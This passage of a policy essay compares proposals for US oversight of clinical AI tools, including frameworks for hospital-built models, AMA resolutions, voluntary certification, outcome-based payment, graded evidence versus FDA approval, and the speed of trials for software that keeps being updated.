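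Many hospitals build their own AI. Most academic centres consider these systems exempt from FDA oversight, which applies only to firms that sell across state lines, according to Weissman in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics*. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2026 that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He wants them regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. In 2025, Gottlieb had argued that the FDA's approach to some AI in medical records could conflict with the intent of the law, according to Craven's *Gottlieb* (2025).

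A separate framework for hospital-built models would have to deal with a conflict of interest, since the hospital would be using its own model and might be the only one testing it. An outside grader would help, although the hospital might have to pay for one. Removing a bad tool would be easier than with a commercial product, because the hospital could switch it off the same day without breaking a contract. Updates would be harder to track, because the hospital's own data scientists could retrain the model whenever they liked.

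UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* instead recommends a unified approach, whoever develops the tool. It points out that dozens of sepsis models are on the market and hospitals can't compare even basic facts about them, such as which predictors they use. Congress could partly reconcile the two proposals by writing separate rules for academic centres but requiring every developer to publish the same facts.

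### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA) says the FDA's oversight of generative AI should depend on risk. In June 2026, its House of Delegates also passed a resolution on AI tools in general. The resolution told AMA leaders to seek laws and regulations requiring tools to work at the treating physician's direction and to "have transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy", according to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026).

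The AMA would therefore add public evidence to regulation. Auditable data could give graders access to results they can't see now, although auditable data on old scans can still fail to show that patients benefit. The association wants the evidence early, and its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote about Utah's autonomous prescribing pilot that physicians must be able to trust that systems "have been rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care" (Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

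Requiring a physician's direction is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because radiologists in experiments often accepted wrong suggestions. The requirement also protects physicians' jobs. The legal scholar Nicholson Price assumes that clinicians will miss errors. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) to test how systems perform with minimal clinician oversight. He also wants experts to audit random samples of the systems' work once they are on the market. Random audits would also suit products that keep changing, since the sample would always come from the current version.

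The rules that lawmakers and the FDA adopt would determine who pays under the AMA's approach. Provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This would spare hospitals the expense but leave much of the testing to companies with a stake in the result.

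### Voluntary certification

CHAI planned a network of assurance labs to evaluate AI products, but scrapped the idea. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes the objections. Critics including the venture capital firm a16z argued that CHAI's leaders came from incumbents such as Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and that large companies would gain control over which products reached the market. Intellectual property was another problem, especially if academic medical centres were to host the labs. Some Trump administration officials also objected to CHAI's ties to the Biden administration.

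The Joint Commission's certificate, introduced in June 2026, is a current example of voluntary certification. It covers a hospital's governance of AI and doesn't grade products, so there is no product certificate to withdraw when a tool fails. The hospital has to rely on its own monitoring to notice the failure or a harmful update. Even a hospital that governs AI well may have to choose between products with hardly any evidence.

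CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, now considers the lack of proof that tools work a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Several states are setting up sandboxes, where companies can test health AI under supervision. A state can relax its own rules, such as those on who may prescribe, but not federal device law. Sandboxes could supply evidence for grades if the states made companies publish all their results, including the bad ones.

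### Paying for results

Insurers could reward good evidence without changing who may sell a device. Lunde and colleagues complain that insurers currently cover cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms, told Congress that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, should pay for AI that meets specific goals for cost and quality, at a price based on the value it creates (Obermeyer (2025), in *Obermeyer Written Testimony*).

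CMS already has a related programme, ACCESS, which pays for outcomes instead of visits. Its rates are set at a level where providers need software to treat enough patients, according to Ballinger's *The government wants AI doctors*, an article on the website of a company that sells health tests.

An insurer can pay for outcomes without evidence that a tool works. Suppose it pays $100 for each patient whose blood pressure comes under control. With a new app, 600 of 1,000 patients reach the target, but 550 would have reached it anyway. The insurer pays $60,000 for 50 additional successes, or $1,200 each. Without a comparison group, it can't tell this app from one that made no difference. Providers might also prefer patients who are easy to treat.

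Payment based on results works well with updates because a new version that gets worse results earns less, without anyone having to regrade it. But the tool stays on sale, and a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would barely change the total payment.

### How the proposals compare

| | Who judges | Who pays for the evidence | If the tool fails | If the tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-phase plan | FDA, then insurers and hospitals | Companies, with possible grants for phase 1 | Insurers may refuse to pay | Agreed change plans and triggers for retesting |
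| Expiring clearance | FDA | No funder named | Clearance lapses | No rule given |
| Joint Commission certificate | The Commission, looking at the hospital | The hospital, for its own monitoring | Hospital decides | Hospital has to notice |
| Payment for outcomes | The insurer | The insurer, through its payments | Provider earns less | Payments follow the new results |
| Grade in place of approval | Independent graders | Often vendors, who fund many of the studies | Grade may fall | GRASP has no clear rule |

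Of the five proposals, only an expiring clearance would automatically remove a failed product from the market. Gottlieb and the AMA are asking for new legislation or regulation, so the details of their proposals would depend on what Congress and the FDA wrote.

### The case for replacement

The most common argument against relying on approval is probably that it is slow. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearHealth, argues that review before sale can feel like the only real chance to stop a product, which often biases the decision towards "no". This is hard to reconcile with the more than 1,600 authorised AI devices, although few of them produce free text. Obermeyer calls regulators' processes lengthy and opaque. He wants the FDA to focus on how well a system predicts in representative data it has not seen, which he thinks would also help smaller companies. The U.S.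 Chamber of Commerce warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools.

People can die because a useful tool is delayed or because a harmful one is released too soon. Suppose ten tools go on sale six months earlier because nobody has to review them. Nine each prevent 100 deaths a year, so the earlier start saves 450 lives. The tenth, which a review would have stopped, causes 400 deaths a year. After 13 and a half months, it has caused 450 deaths, as many as the earlier start prevented. Whether the faster system is better therefore depends on how quickly somebody notices the bad tool and removes it.

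A stronger argument for graded evidence is that outsiders can check a GRASP report much more easily than an FDA decision. However, Congress could make FDA decisions easier to check by requiring fuller public summaries, while keeping the FDA's power to refuse a device.

Grades also draw attention to a device's benefit, which a company doesn't have to prove to get 510(k) clearance. Clearance looks the same whatever the evidence, so a company gets little reward for having better evidence.

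Graded evidence could add the most, at the least risk, for software that the FDA doesn't review. A grade wouldn't replace approval for exempt tools or models that hospitals build themselves, so most of the objections to replacing approval don't apply. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded to the agency's January guidance on decision support by calling for research to keep up with deployment.

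### The case against replacement

A grader can't stop a company from selling a dangerous product. Hospitals might avoid a tool with a low grade, but only if they had seen the grade. Patients who use AI directly are even less likely to look up a grade. They often lack the expertise to recognise errors, so these tools may need stricter controls, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

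Giving grades legal force would make some of their weaknesses matter more than they do in a guide for buyers. If the law let companies sell anything that GRASP graded B or above, a tool with a good usability study could stay on the market even if it harmed patients in every trial. Lawmakers could add a rule that serious harm overrides the grade, and a body to enforce it, but that would create another regulator.

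Graders have no legal power to demand unpublished studies. If grades decided which products could be sold, companies would have even more reason to hide bad results.

Companies already sponsored 32 of the 34 trials in Lunde and colleagues' census. If companies also paid the graders and could choose among them, strict graders would lose business to lenient ones. Regulators charge companies fees too, but a company that the FDA turns down can't apply to a rival agency in the same country. European notified bodies do compete for customers, which is partly why public authorities supervise them. Funding graders through a public levy on all companies would be safer than letting each company hire its own.

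Companies would also look for the easiest way to earn each level. With a limited budget, a company would try to earn its A1 from a small trial of reading time rather than a trial with the roughly 47,000 patients needed to detect a doubling of serious misses. Testing a tool on a second set of easy images could raise it from C2 to C1 without showing how it handles difficult cases. This already happens to some extent when grades only influence buyers, but it would get much worse if a company's whole business depended on reaching a certain letter.

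Some critics of the FDA compare AI with doctors, who are licensed, credentialed and re-evaluated throughout their careers. RealClearHealth uses the comparison to argue for combining review before sale with monitoring afterwards. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Bressman asks what it would mean for hospitals to credential AI tools locally if models had some kind of licence. The analogy supports using graded evidence alongside approval, since a hospital may study a surgeon's record before hiring her but would still require a licence.

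### Are trials too slow for software?

A company may update its product several times during a trial, so the tested version can be obsolete by the time the results appear. The Swedish mammography trial started enrolling women in April 2021, and its main results came out in 2026. Lunde and colleagues want many more trials but acknowledge this problem.

That trial was slow because the researchers had to wait up to two years for interval cancers. Other outcomes take much less time to measure. The nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham recorded more than 1,000 visits a day during their sepsis study. At that rate, they could enrol 2,000 patients in two days and 47,000 in about six weeks, then wait a month to count deaths within 30 days. Real trials would take longer, because not every patient would be eligible and the researchers would need ethical approval and working software at each site. Even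 so, a company could reasonably leave its product unchanged for a few months.

Many findings also hold for later versions of an AI system. In the British trial of AI for prioritising chest X-rays, for example, patients would have faced the same long queue for CT scans even with a more accurate version. Favourable findings are less likely to hold, because an update can break something that used to work. However, a hospital can check the new version's accuracy on stored cases without repeating the trial.

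When a company releases an update, a hospital group could test it by giving it to a random half of its wards and keeping the others on the old version for a month. This comparison would show whether the update changed care, but not whether either version was better than no AI. It would detect large problems much sooner than small ones.

Continuous evaluation of this kind needs staff and shared data. Rariy, one of the experts in RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI*, wants this evaluation to extend beyond academic centres to community sites, home care and virtual care. She sees the infrastructure as the main challenge. Most hospitals lack that infrastructure, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, concludes that a few well-resourced institutions hold most of the capacity to oversee AI.

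The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address the shortage of resources, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, also favours targeted monitoring, using existing safety processes and health data networks to limit the burden. Focusing on the riskiest devices makes sense as long as someone occasionally checks the others, since a device that regulators consider low-risk may turn out to be riskier than they thought.
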